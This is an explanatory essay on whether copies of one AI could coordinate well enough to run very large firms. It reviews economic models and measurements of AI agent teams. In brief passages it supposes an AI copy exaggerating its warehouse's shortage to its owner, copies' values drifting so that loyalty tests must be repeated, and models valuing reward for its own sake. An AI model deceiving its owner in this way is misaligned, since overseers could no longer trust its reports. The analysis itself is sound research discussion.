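One of these advantages comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one company has a monopoly on engines, which cost 20 each to make. Another has a monopoly on tractors. Each tractor needs one engine and costs nothing else to make, and the company can sell Q tractors at a price of 100 − Q each. The engine maker earns most by charging 60 per engine. The tractor maker then sells 20 tractors at 80, and the two companies earn 1,200 between them. If they merge, the tractor division gets its engines at cost and sells 40 tractors at 60, and the merged company earns 1,600. Human companies could gain from such mergers too, but Dai thinks their internal costs eventually cancel the benefit.

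Bostrom made a more cautious claim about scale. In a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Dai's post, he expected an AI to avoid "a sizeable chunk" of the inefficiencies that come from conflicting interests, because its parts need not have different preferences from the whole.

Dwarkesh Patel gives the most detailed picture in a 2025 essay that imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central version learns from everything the copies see, and they exchange internal states directly instead of writing to one another. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

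### Same weights, different aims

These arguments are strongest for limits that arise because people want different things. A warehouse manager with a bonus for never running out of stock has a reason to hide spare stock from head office. A copy that shares head office's aims has no such reason, so the owner can spend less on bonuses, audits and surprise checks.

Dai adds that people with different values often can't get information from each other just by asking. A monopolist that knew the most each buyer would pay could charge each a penny less than that and lose no sales. But buyers won't reveal this, so the monopolist sets one price, and some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. Copies with the same values could ask each other and believe the answers.

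That applies only to dealings inside the organization. An AI that owned warehouses would have human customers, suppliers and regulators, who would still have reasons to hide things from it. Outside shareholders might be worse off than they are now. Patel expects the conflict between managers and shareholders to intensify, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than before.

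The copies might not agree either. Two copies can have identical weights and still want different things if their aims refer to whoever holds them. Philosophers call such aims indexical, after words like "my" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of a person who wants to climb Mount Kilimanjaro and doesn't achieve that goal if a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want to be the one that helps the user, in which case it wouldn't achieve its goal if another copy helped instead.

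Suppose two copies each run a warehouse and there is one spare truck, which would save the northern warehouse $10,000 or the southern one $12,000. If both copies want to maximize the owner's total profit, they send the truck south. If each wants to maximize the profit of "my warehouse", the northern copy wants the truck for itself and might exaggerate its shortage to get it. The owner then still has a principal-agent problem, even though the copies differ only in their contexts and would switch sides if they swapped warehouses.

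Whether an AI ends up with aims of this kind depends partly on its training, in which a developer scores the model's actions and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers a model that comes to value this score, or reward. The model might care only about the reward for its current task, or about the reward that all copies with its weights receive. Suppose several copies write a program together and the developer scores each on its own part. A copy that spends ten minutes helping another has less time for its own part and may score lower, even if it saves the other copy an hour. Such training favors caring only about the reward for the current task.

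Other pressures favor the broader one. For example, the texts that models learn from usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. The same post tentatively gives a 55% chance that near-future models that value reward for its own sake would care only about the current task's reward, and a 45% chance that they would care about reward more broadly, though these figures are one writer's guesses.

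The researcher Alex Meinke points to another kind of training, in which a model hands parts of a job to copies of itself, or continues a job after its full context is replaced with a summary. The copies succeed or fail together, which gives the model an incentive to identify with its other instances. Meinke expects that developers currently do much more of this than of training that sets copies against each other.

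Developers have some influence over whether copies act as one agent. Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that economists usually take the boundaries between agents as given, whereas people who design AI systems have to choose those boundaries and each agent's goals. Identical weights don't determine whether copies act as one agent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* distinguishes having the same weights from sharing memory, reward or a role in training, and two copies could have the same weights without sharing any of these.

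### Orders that everyone wants to follow

Subordinates who share their superior's aims can still misunderstand an order. If misunderstanding caused most of the control loss, shared aims alone wouldn't allow a much taller hierarchy.

Copies should also reduce misunderstanding, mainly because an AI owner could do without most layers of management. An AI could assign one copy to each warehouse and give it the original order to cut stock, along with the warehouse's records. If 90% of an order survives each link, 48% reaches workers seven links away, but 90% reaches those one link away. The sender could also test the order first by giving it to a copy with the recipient's context and checking what that copy would do.

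Patel goes further and predicts almost no miscommunication, because copies could exchange the numbers that a model computes internally as it works, which can carry more detail than a written message. But perfect transmission wouldn't fix an unclear order. If the owner never considered whether spare parts for ambulances count as slow-selling stock, the order won't contain the answer, however accurately the copies pass it on.

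A copy's context also affects how it interprets an order. A copy that has spent the week negotiating with a bank may take "reduce our exposure" to mean repaying loans, while one that has been reading about a coming storm may start moving goods inland. The two have the same weights and goals, but neither knows what is in the other's context.

When copies misread an order, they are likely to misread it in the same way. Suppose each reader has a 5% chance of misreading a particular order. If a hundred human managers read it independently, about five will get it wrong, and their warehouses will look different from the rest. A hundred copies with similar contexts might have a 5% chance of all getting it wrong, and otherwise all read it correctly. The average loss is the same, but head office would find the mistake harder to notice because no warehouse would stand out.

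### More attention, but not more agreement

Of these limits, copying most directly eases the one on attention. An AI owner whose managers run out of hours, as they do in Garicano's model, can start more copies. Patel argues that the attention of an AI chief executive would be limited only by the number of chips it ran on, and that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central version alone. If each extra warehouse needs one more copy and the price of a copy stays constant, the cost of managing each extra warehouse stays constant too, and attention does not limit the firm's size.

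The copies still have to coordinate their decisions. Suppose a hundred copies see the same list of a hundred jobs and each picks one at random. On average, about 37 jobs will go undone, because the chance that nobody picks any given job is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the copies don't choose at random, they may all pick the same job for the same reason, leaving 99 undone. Numbering the copies solves this problem, but coordination is harder when the right choice for one copy depends on what the others have found. If fifty copies each discover an excellent use for the company's last million dollars, somebody has to compare all fifty.

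Sharing memories would help. In the extract that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom suggests that a billion copies could synchronize their databases periodically, so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. Putting a fact in a shared database is easy, but a copy can't use the fact in a decision until it looks it up, and it may not know there is anything to look for.

As the number of copies grows, it soon becomes impractical for every copy to read everything. Suppose each copy writes a 100-word report every hour and can read 10,000 words a second. With 36,000 copies, each spends six minutes of every hour reading the others' reports. With 360,000, reading takes the whole hour, and with a billion, a copy would need almost four months to read one hour's reports. Past some size, the copies need others to select or summarize reports for them, which brings back the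 delays that Radner studied. Fast copies would keep these delays short, but the summaries would still leave out some information.

An owner could avoid all this reading by training the new information into the weights, as Patel proposes, so that every later copy starts with it. This would work well for skills and slowly changing facts, but less well for this morning's stock levels unless training became very fast. Each change to the weights might also alter the model's aims, so the owner would have to repeat any tests of loyalty. The smaller, specialized versions that Patel expects the central AI to create would need the same tests, since their weights would differ from the original's. Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialize and probably keep the same values, but gives no evidence for this.

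Distance matters much less for machines than for brains. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 meters per second, while light travels at 300,000 kilometers per second. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still send a signal between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. Copies on opposite sides of the Earth would wait a fraction of a second for each other's messages, which would hardly affect a decision such as where to build a factory.

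### What the copy on the spot knows

An AI could put a copy at every site, with cameras and access to all the records. A foreman may keep bad news from head office because it could get the site closed, but the copy would have no reason to hide anything. Much of the local knowledge that companies lose today would therefore reach head office.

A copy would still have to recognize which facts were worth reporting. Suppose the copy at one warehouse sees its largest customer packing up and assumes the customer is moving to a bigger building nearby, while a copy at head office is about to lend that customer money. The packing matters to the loan decision, but neither copy has a reason to ask the other about it. Faster communication would let the warehouse copy send everything it sees, but head office would then have to find the one important item among millions.

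Patel notes that limits on communication can be useful. People who have to keep a message short must work out what matters, so AI firms may want their copies to keep writing to each other instead of sharing everything. Easier communication also creates new coordination problems. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* observes that people in small communities had few large-scale coordination problems, and that these have multiplied as long-distance contact has become easier. A maker of doilies can now sell to strangers anywhere, but has to find the few who want one.

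Keeping local knowledge may also conflict with keeping the copies' aims the same. A copy that has run one site for a year knows the site's customers and the faults of its machines, but the copy's values may have changed. Shulman's remedy is to delete it and start again from the saved version, which would erase what it had learned. The copy could leave notes, but much local knowledge is hard to write down. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new version after the copy has learned what it needs. The new version would keep the knowledge, but also any change in values.

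Some facts aren't available to any copy until something happens in the physical world. Bostrom expects that machines could take in more data by adding millions of sensors, but somebody has to build and install them, and they can't measure next month's harvest. Suppose it takes 10 days to plan a new cold store and 20 days to build it. An AI that planned instantly would finish in 20 days instead of 30. If it thought a hundred times as fast as a person, it could spend the equivalent of about five and a half years of human thinking time preparing for many possible outcomes during construction, but it couldn't find out whether the doors leaked until the store was built.

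### Shah's objection and Dai's answers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized Dai's post for a newsletter and found the argument compelling for human-level AGIs that do what a particular person wants. He doubted that it applied to a collection of AI services, each optimized for a different task, because their aims might conflict. Dai agreed and saw this as a reason for competition to favor a single AGI.

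Shah also questioned whether conflicting aims are the main drawback of size. Shah had worked in large companies and had not felt at odds with their goals, but had found their plans, to the extent they had any, too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly loyal workers would do better without the explanation. Shah added that different parts of an organization may be good at different things, which could also make them harder to coordinate.

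Dai answered that an owner could avoid most of these costs by coordinating less. The economist Robin Hanson had described a company whose divisions each operate like a separate firm, while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Economists call this selective intervention. Dai argued that if workers and managers all had the same aims, a company could always use this structure, so being larger should never make it do worse.

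Suppose each unit an AI owns earns 10 and costs 1 to run by itself, and coordinating any two units costs another 0.001. If the AI coordinated every pair, adding a unit to the R it already had would cost 1 + 0.001R, so it would stop growing at about 9,000 units. But if it can skip any pair whose coordination brings in less than 0.001, another unit is worth adding however many it already has, because that unit earns 10 and needn't cost more than 1. This assumes that the AI can cheaply tell which pairs are worth coordinating.

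Shah replied that divisions of one company would survive or fail together, so the owner would lose what can be learned from watching separate firms succeed or fail, though Shah guessed that this loss was small. Dai pointed out that each division could keep its own accounts and the owner could close divisions that lost money, although it might be hard to judge how much a division contributed to the others. Shah had been assuming that each division would become the only producer in its field, leaving the owner nothing to replace it with. That is close to Rothbard's worry about a firm with no outside market.

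By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims cause significantly larger losses than the other problems. Dai had cited Hanson's list of reasons why firms are inefficient, nearly all of which seemed to involve differences in values. Canbäck's results for large manufacturers offer weak support for Shah's view. But nobody in the exchange had measurements that separated losses due to conflicting aims from losses due to the other problems.

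Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai couldn't find where Hanson had listed the other factors, and asked about them but got no reply. The warehouse examples suggest that copies can coordinate poorly without disagreeing about anything, if they choose the same job, read the same order in different contexts, or each hold half of an important fact.

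## Would cheaper coordination make firms larger or smaller?

Even if copies of one AI coordinate imperfectly, they may do it more cheaply than people, which would seem to favor larger firms. But AI can also make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work, and a firm that can easily buy from others has less reason to do everything itself.

Under Coase's condition, cheaper coordination can make firms larger or smaller. Suppose organizing the nth transaction inside a firm costs 0.01n, while using the market costs 10 per transaction. The firm grows to 1,000 transactions. If AI halves only the internal cost, the firm grows to 2,000. If AI halves only the market cost, the firm shrinks to 500. If both costs fall by half, the firm stays at 1,000.

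### How coordination determines the best size

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model what happens inside firms that can employ people, AI copies or both. They separate two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, and it raises output by the same proportion at every firm size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output changes as the firm grows.

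In the version they use for illustration, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces this much per worker:

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y* × 1/(1+m), with φ = 7/4

F is the firm's total output and L is its competence. The factor with φ is the gain from dividing up the work. It grows quickly in small firms and then levels off, never multiplying output by more than e^1.75, or about 5.75. The factor (1+m)^y* is what workers gain by building on one another's output, where y* is the coordination parameter averaged over everyone in the firm. The factor 1/(1+m) is the loss from splitting attention among more colleagues.

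The last two factors combine into (1+m)^(y*−1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y* is below 1. Taking the logarithm of output per worker and setting its derivative to zero gives

φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y*)/(1+m)

and therefore a best size of

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

L does not appear in the formula for the best size, so making every worker twice as skilled doubles output but leaves the best size the same. The table shows output per worker in multiples of L.

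| y* | Best size | Output per worker at the best size | Output per worker with a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 | 3.80 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 5.01 |
| 1.05 | No limit | Keeps rising | 11.48 |

At exactly 1, output per worker approaches 5.75 as the firm grows but never reaches it. Imas and colleagues admit the formula is a little ad hoc, so the sizes are illustrations, not forecasts.

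A firm that grows far past its best size loses most of its output per worker when y* is 0.75, but very little when y* is 0.99. At 0.99, a firm with a million workers produces only 7% less per worker than a firm with 174.

The best size is therefore a poor guide to where an AI would stop acquiring things. In the model, competition pushes firms toward the size with the lowest cost per unit and leaves them no profit. An owner with less competition could keep expanding the firm as long as each addition earned more than it cost. Suppose y* is 0.99 and each copy in a firm of 174 earns twice what it costs to run. If prices didn't change, the millionth copy would still earn about 1.8 times what it costs.

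Williamson had an owner of this kind in mind. In the earlier example with 90% compliance, output grew in proportion to the number of workers raised to the power 0.946, and the best firm had 2.7 million production workers. With y* set to 0.946, the formula above gives a best size of 31. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about competition and the division of labor, since output per worker falls at the same rate in both once a firm is large.

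### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues apply the formula to an economy of 14 people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six are writers, with the reverse. All twelve have a y* of 0.75. The other two, the coordinators, have a skill of only 1 in each task but a y* of 0.97. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is low if either skill is low. A firm of coders therefore has a competence of 1.8, while an even mix of coders and writers has 5. Adding a coordinator to a mixed firm of six lowers its average skill but raises its best size to seven.

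Firms can also run any number of copies of an AI at a fixed computing cost per copy. They sell in two markets. In the deep market, buyers will take any quantity at nearly the same price. In the niche market, the price falls to zero once firms offer 200 units. For each of four regimes, the table describes the AI and gives the size of firm it forms in the deep market.

| Regime | AI's skill at each task | AI's y* | AI firm in the deep market |
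|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm |
| Artificial superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm |

Minimal AGI has at least the average person's competence and coordination, but it doesn't beat the best person at every task and its y* is below 1. In the example, it exactly matches the average. All 14 people keep their jobs, but the AGI copies increase output and lower the price of that output, so coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90.

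Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at both tasks, but its y* is no higher than 1. In the example, each copy produces about seven times as much as before, yet the best AI firm still has seven copies. Human coordinators now earn more than coders and writers, because they help very productive copies work together.

Supercooperative AI has a y* above 1 but is not better than the best person at every task. In the example, its copies are only as skilled as an average person, yet they take over the deep market as a single firm. Human firms survive in the niche market, which has too few buyers for a giant firm to realize its advantage. Artificial superintelligence also has a y* above 1, and it beats everyone at both tasks and at coordination. It forms a giant firm too, although coders and writers still find work in the niche market.

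Better task skills can make firms smaller by changing whom they employ. Suppose half of a firm's workers are people with a y* of 0.9 and half are copies with a y* of 0.7. The average y* is 0.8, and the best size is about eight. If the copies get better at coding and the firm raises their share to three quarters, the average y* falls to 0.75 and the best size falls to six.

The reverse happens if the AI coordinates better than people. Suppose people have a y* of 0.85 and the copies 0.95, again in equal numbers, so the best size is about 17. If the copies improve to 0.97, the best size rises to 18. A larger firm benefits more from good coordination, so it has a reason to replace people with copies. If copies then become three quarters of the workforce, the best size rises to 28.

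### The jump to a single firm

As y* approaches 1, the best firm size grows faster and faster. In a market that needs the output of about 100,000 copies, the best arrangement at a y* of 0.99 is 575 firms with 174 copies each. If y* is slightly above 1, the best arrangement is a single firm with all the copies. Imas and colleagues prove more generally that as a market grows very large, each firm's share of it shrinks toward zero if y* is below 1, while nearly all output comes from firms as large as the market if y* is above 1.

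The gain in productivity is much smaller than the change in structure. At a y* of 0.99, a single firm with all 100,000 copies would produce about 5% less per copy than the 575 separate firms. Even this small difference determines the industry's structure in the model, because an outsider can offer to replace a whole industry at once, and the offer succeeds if it leaves no worker or consumer worse off. Imas and colleagues expect that in real industries, regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity constraints and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a complete takeover.

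Demand limits even a firm with a y* above 1. Once it supplies everyone who wants its product, it can sell more only by cutting the price, and eventually even a lower price won't increase sales. Better coordination then reduces the number of copies it needs. If buyers want a million units and each copy has average human skill, one firm needs about 59,000 copies at a y* of 1.05, 15,000 at 1.2 and 1,400 at 1.6. The firm still controls the whole market, so a fall in the number of copies doesn't mean that its position has weakened.

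Demand limits what a firm can sell in one market, but an AI that ran out of buyers for tractors could start making trucks. Each firm in the model produces a single good, so the model doesn't show how many markets one owner could enter.

The threshold comes from the general version of the model, which assumes that a very large firm's output grows as a fixed power of its size. If that power is above 1, nothing inside the firm limits its growth. Imas and colleagues don't derive the power from how AI copies exchange information or make decisions. They give reasons why AI could cross the threshold, such as copies sharing weights, passing on their complete working state and having a common objective, but they say that whether and when it will is "an empirical question". They also interpret early measurements of teams of AI agents as showing that the power is well below 1 today.

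Even if y* were measured above 1, it might not stay there at larger sizes. Fifty copies can each read everything the others write, but in the earlier example, 360,000 copies would have spent all their time reading. Output per copy could therefore rise until a team reached some size and then fall. The parameter also combines conflicting aims, poor communication and misunderstood norms in one number, so an estimate of it wouldn't show which was holding a team back.

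### Decisions that AI can't make cheaper

Some supervision may stay expensive however good AI becomes. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models managers who have one unit of time each and spend a fraction c of it on every worker they supervise. AI lowers this cost, but only down to a floor f:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + K)

Here c₀ is the cost without AI, and K measures how much the firm has invested in AI that helps with coordination. The largest span of control is 1/c. It grows without limit as K rises if there is no floor on c, but it cannot exceed 1/f if there is one. The table uses values from Farach's numerical illustration, with c₀ = 0.3.

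| K | Span with no floor | Span with a floor of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 33 | 12 |
| 99 | 333 | 16 |
| 999 | 3,333 | 16.6 |

The floor represents important decisions that nobody can easily test in advance. For example, AI tools in a newsroom can draft routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested one. Farach assumes the floor and doesn't measure it.

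As in Garicano's model, a limit on how many people each manager can supervise need not limit the size of the firm. With a floor of 0.06, a firm would always need about 64,000 managers across all layers for every million workers. Farach notes that a firm that can freely add managers faces an extra cost but no hard limit on its size. The floor would stop growth only if managers were scarce, or if too much of the owner's intention were lost as it passed down through the layers.

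Copies of an AI could make managers much less scarce. If a copy can decide as well as the editor, the floor becomes an amount of computing time that the owner can buy. Cheap trials would also lower the floor, because an AI could simulate a thousand warehouse layouts instead of relying on someone's judgment. The floor would be harder to lower for decisions that take years to prove right or wrong, such as where to dig a mine. A law that requires a person to approve certain decisions would keep human managers scarce even if copies could do the job.

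### When the market gets cheaper too

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once and negotiate with many of them for months, because it doesn't get tired or have other work to do. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Coase's condition implies that firms will shrink if internal costs stay the same, though Shahidi and colleagues don't say this.

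Cheap agents can also congest a market. If AI lets everyone apply for a thousand jobs, employers have to sort through far more applications, and a customized cover letter is no longer strong evidence that the applicant wants the job. Sellers may respond to buyers' agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open how much AI will improve markets overall. They also set superintelligent AI aside, so their analysis covers agents that people and companies use, not an AI with large holdings of its own.

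*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) considers both kinds of cost and predicts different results for different industries. Its argument for smaller firms is based on how software connects. If 100 specialized AI services each need their own connection to every other, there are 4,950 connections to maintain, but 100 are enough if they all follow one common standard. A company could then buy almost every task from outside specialists and keep only the work of passing on requests and checking results.

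Checking the results could still be expensive. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves k services as

b·k^g + d·q·k²

The first term is the cost of checking each service's work with tests that the company can reuse. Klein and Wieczorek assume that g is below 1, so this cost grows more slowly than the number of services. The second term is the cost of making the results consistent with one another, and q is how often this is necessary. With b = d = 1, g = 0.5 and k = 16, the total cost is 4 if the results never have to be made consistent, about 30 on average if they do in one task out of ten, and 260 if they always do. Klein and Wieczorek accept that buying everything from outside would not work for tightly connected tasks, such as keeping a bank's central accounts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise expect central ownership to prevail where units depend heavily on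 one another.

Klein and Wieczorek think firms will grow where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, because AI reduces Williamson's control loss there. They expect firms to break up where knowledge quickly goes out of date, as in law, medicine and software. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep a legal research system current. A law firm that builds its own system pays all of it, while a specialist with 200 clients can spread the cost across them at $5,000 each. The specialist can also update its system without waiting for the rest of a large company, and clients can drop the specialist if its system falls behind.

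This argument is weaker for an AI with very large holdings. An owner of 200 law firms could spread the same $1 million across all of them, so the specialist's main advantage comes from size. The owner could also use selective intervention to let each unit update its own system, although the owner might replace a failing unit less readily than an outside client would.

Klein and Wieczorek expect a few enormous companies to run the coordinating layer while many specialists do the work, with mid-sized companies squeezed between them. If a coordinating company came to control which services customers could find and what they paid, much of the centralization would return. Klein and Wieczorek have a commercial interest in the prediction, which they disclose, because they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for the kind of business they describe. They haven't tested the prediction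 against data on firm sizes.

### What the predictions depend on

Hadfield and Koh give several reasons to expect a few large firms. A firm can train better AI agents on the data its agents produce as they work, and every copy in the firm then benefits. An AI that learns one business may also do well in others, and cheaper coordination could let one company have many unrelated skills. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which an economy suddenly shifts from many specialized firms to a few that operate across many industries. AI might also speed up research and so create new products and markets, which would make demand less of a limit on a firm's growth.

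Hadfield and Koh, like Klein and Wieczorek, start from the fact that an improved AI system is expensive to create and cheap to copy. The two pairs disagree mainly about who will own the improvement. If a firm learns from its own operations and keeps the results private, larger firms learn more and gain an advantage. If specialists learn from many clients and sell the results to anyone, a small firm can have tools as good as a large one's. So the outcome depends partly on who controls the data and whether AI developers sell their best systems or keep them for their own businesses.

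Imas and colleagues and Shahidi and colleagues disagree less directly. Firms in the Imas model sell to consumers and never choose between making an input and buying it, so a fall in the cost of using the market can't make them smaller. Shahidi and colleagues concentrate on that cost and don't model how output changes as a firm grows. Both groups could be right about the force they study. Predicting the net effect would require knowing whether AI reduces the cost of organizing a transaction inside the firm more than the cost of using the market, for the last transaction the firm organizes itself. Neither group estimates this.

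If y* were above 1, organizing another transaction inside the firm would get cheaper as the firm grew, so Coase's rising internal cost would disappear, at least for work that the copies could do. Even very low market costs might not shrink a firm that was already large. If y* stays below 1, a moderate fall in market costs could shrink firms.

Early signs point to smaller firms, at least by number of employees. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups founded at the same time. They consider this consistent with AI that is already good at tasks but still poor at coordinating. But employment statistics don't count AI copies, so a company with ten employees would look like a small business even if it ran 10,000 copies. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring a firm's size by its human workforce plus the computing power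 it rents for its agents.

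## How much does coordination cost teams of AI agents today?

The most detailed figures on what copies of one AI lose by working together come from *Avalon-M1* (2026), in which Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a mid-sized language model to staff a small simulated company. One copy acts as chief executive (CEO) and can hire up to eight others as specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. The copies have the same weights, so they differ only in their contexts, starting with the job description the CEO writes for each new hire. They share files and a message board, and each can read another's complete working record.

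The researchers gave these teams tasks with a deadline, then adjusted the weights based on how well the whole team did, without judging each copy's contribution. Because no copy was scored individually, conflicting aims probably account for little of what these teams lose.

### How much time goes on coordination

A team's coordination share is the fraction of its working time that members spend dealing with each other instead of working on the task. Zarov and colleagues measured it for teams of AI copies on long software and betting tasks, counting time spent on hiring, messages, reports, reading each other's work and using a shared archive. The share rose from 12% in teams that could hire one specialist to 27% in those that could hire four and 30% in those that could hire eight.

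They compared these results with two simple models. In the first, every pair of n agents keeps in touch. Each agent has n − 1 contacts, and each contact takes a fraction c of its time, so the coordination share is c(n − 1). In the second, a reporting tree, every agent except the top one has a single boss, so there are n − 1 links. Each link takes a fraction c of both agents' time, so the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n. The table uses the best-fitting c for each model, 0.162 for the tree and 0.048 for contact between all pairs.

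| Team size, including the CEO | Measured share | Reporting tree | Every pair in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| 20 | Not measured | 31% | 91% |

The tree fits far better. If the same pattern held for larger teams, the share of time each agent loses to coordination would level off at about 32%, and an agent in a team of a thousand would lose hardly more than one in a team of ten. Coordination would then make large teams more expensive without limiting their size, much as managers' wages do in Beckmann's 1960 proof.

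Teams of up to nine are too small to show whether the share levels off, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, because the copies didn't communicate like a tree. Specialists spent no more than about 3% of their time on the CEO, but by the end of training they spent about 6% on each other in teams of up to two specialists and 12% in teams that could hire five to eight.

The copies also read each other's working records much more often in larger teams. The number of reads grew roughly as N^1.87, where N is the number of specialists, so a team with eight specialists made about 49 times as many reads as a team with one. This takes little time so far because models read much faster than they write. On the researchers' machines, a copy could read about 15,000 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word) per second and write about 50. With hundreds of copies, the reading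 would take significant time even at that speed.

The fit also depends on whether the shared archive counts as coordination. Leaving it out lowers the average share per agent from 21% to 12.5% and weakens the evidence for the tree. The CEO also decided how many specialists to hire, so a hard task could have led to both a larger team and more discussion.

Some of this time is well spent, since coordination prevents duplicated work and catches mistakes. Teams that could hire five to eight specialists did best when they spent 15–20% of their time coordinating. They did worse than average when they hardly coordinated or spent more than 40% of their time on it.

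### How output grows with the team

The number of lines of code written by a team of N specialists grew roughly as N^0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one, or 29% as much each. For comparison, Imas and colleagues' threshold for a single giant firm requires output to grow at least in proportion to size.

Time lost to coordination explains only part of this. Teams with eight specialists took about 5.3 times as many turns as teams with one, and the share of time left for the task fell from 88% to 70%. These figures imply that the larger teams did roughly four times as much work on the task, but they produced only 2.3 times as much code. Some of the extra specialists were testing or reviewing code instead of writing it, and some may have repeated each other's work.

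Many of the tasks, such as rewriting an existing program to a fixed specification, also needed only a certain amount of code. To check whether this mattered, Zarov and colleagues separated these tasks from open-ended ones, where many different strategies could work. Code grew as N^0.31 on the fixed tasks, so eight specialists wrote 1.9 times as much as one, and as N^0.66 on the open-ended tasks, so eight wrote 3.9 times as much.

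Even these exponents probably make teams look less productive than they were, because N leaves out the CEO. A team that goes from one specialist to eight grows from two members to nine, only 4.5 times as many. If each member wrote the same amount of code regardless of team size, the exponent would still be only about 0.73. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, since a better program may be shorter. The researchers caution that a range of one to eight specialists is too narrow to support conclusions about much larger teams.

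### Better answers or faster ones?

A team may do better than one agent because it uses more computing. To test this, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as a team with eight specialists. On the tests where the team had beaten an ordinary single agent, the longer-working agent achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. They also ran eight agents that never communicated, then had the same model pick the best of their answers. The selected answers scored, on average, within a point of the team's.

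The team's main advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent took, and a little over half the time the eight separate agents took. A difficult mathematical proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. The researchers calculated these times from the length of each copy's output and the running time of its tools, so the figures leave out delays from busy computers. For an owner whose information quickly goes out of date, this speed could justify using a team even if the answers were no better.

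Nine copies were only about three times as fast as one because much of the work had to happen in order. Between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens were in the longest chain of steps that each depended on the one before. Amdahl's law implies that if a third of a job has to happen in order, no number of copies can finish it more than three times as fast as one copy could.

Hiring and planning also take time at the start. With only three minutes for a research task, a single agent did better than a team, but with five minutes or more the team did better. On engineering and research problems that lasted up to 12 hours, teams capped at two or four specialists overtook a single agent after about 25 minutes but finished only about a point ahead on a 100-point scale. Teams capped at eight finished slightly behind the single agent.

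The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an earlier comparison with a similar result. Stanford researchers tested four models on two sets of reasoning problems, using either a single agent or one of five kinds of team. With equal computing, the single agent nearly always did at least as well. The researchers' explanation resembles Williamson's account of control loss. Some information may be lost each time one agent hands its results to another, whereas a single agent keeps everything in one context.

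A single agent's advantage depends on how well it uses that context. Models tend to overlook things in very long texts, and structured teams did better than one agent when the researchers badly corrupted the input. Teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. The study covered only text problems, without tools, and its models are now well behind the best.

An AI with very large holdings might have to use a team of agents. The records of ten thousand warehouses, for example, wouldn't fit into one context, so the AI would need several copies of itself even if a single agent gave better answers to problems small enough for it to handle.

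### Which tasks can a team divide?

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports a more systematic comparison by Google researchers, who tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, a later version covers 260 combinations, with the same tools and computing for each type of organization.

Teams helped most when agents could work on separate parts of a problem. In financial analysis, for example, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. A team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on these tasks. But on planning tasks where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and Liu think that communication broke up the reasoning and left the agents too little capacity for planning.

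An AI with a million copies can avoid much of this loss by giving such a plan to only one of them. It needs to recognize which jobs it can divide, which may be fairly easy. A simple statistical model based on features such as the number of tools picked the best way to organize the agents for 87% of new combinations, although it explained only about half of the variation in how well they did.

Central coordination also helped contain mistakes. Kim and Liu measured how far one agent's error spread to the final result. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and their results were simply combined at the end, and by 4.4 when a coordinator oversaw the work. The coordinator checked results before using them, so it removed some errors, unlike the layers in Williamson's model.

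The best team size in the Avalon experiments also varied a great deal between tasks.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional office work | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Difficult software changes | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
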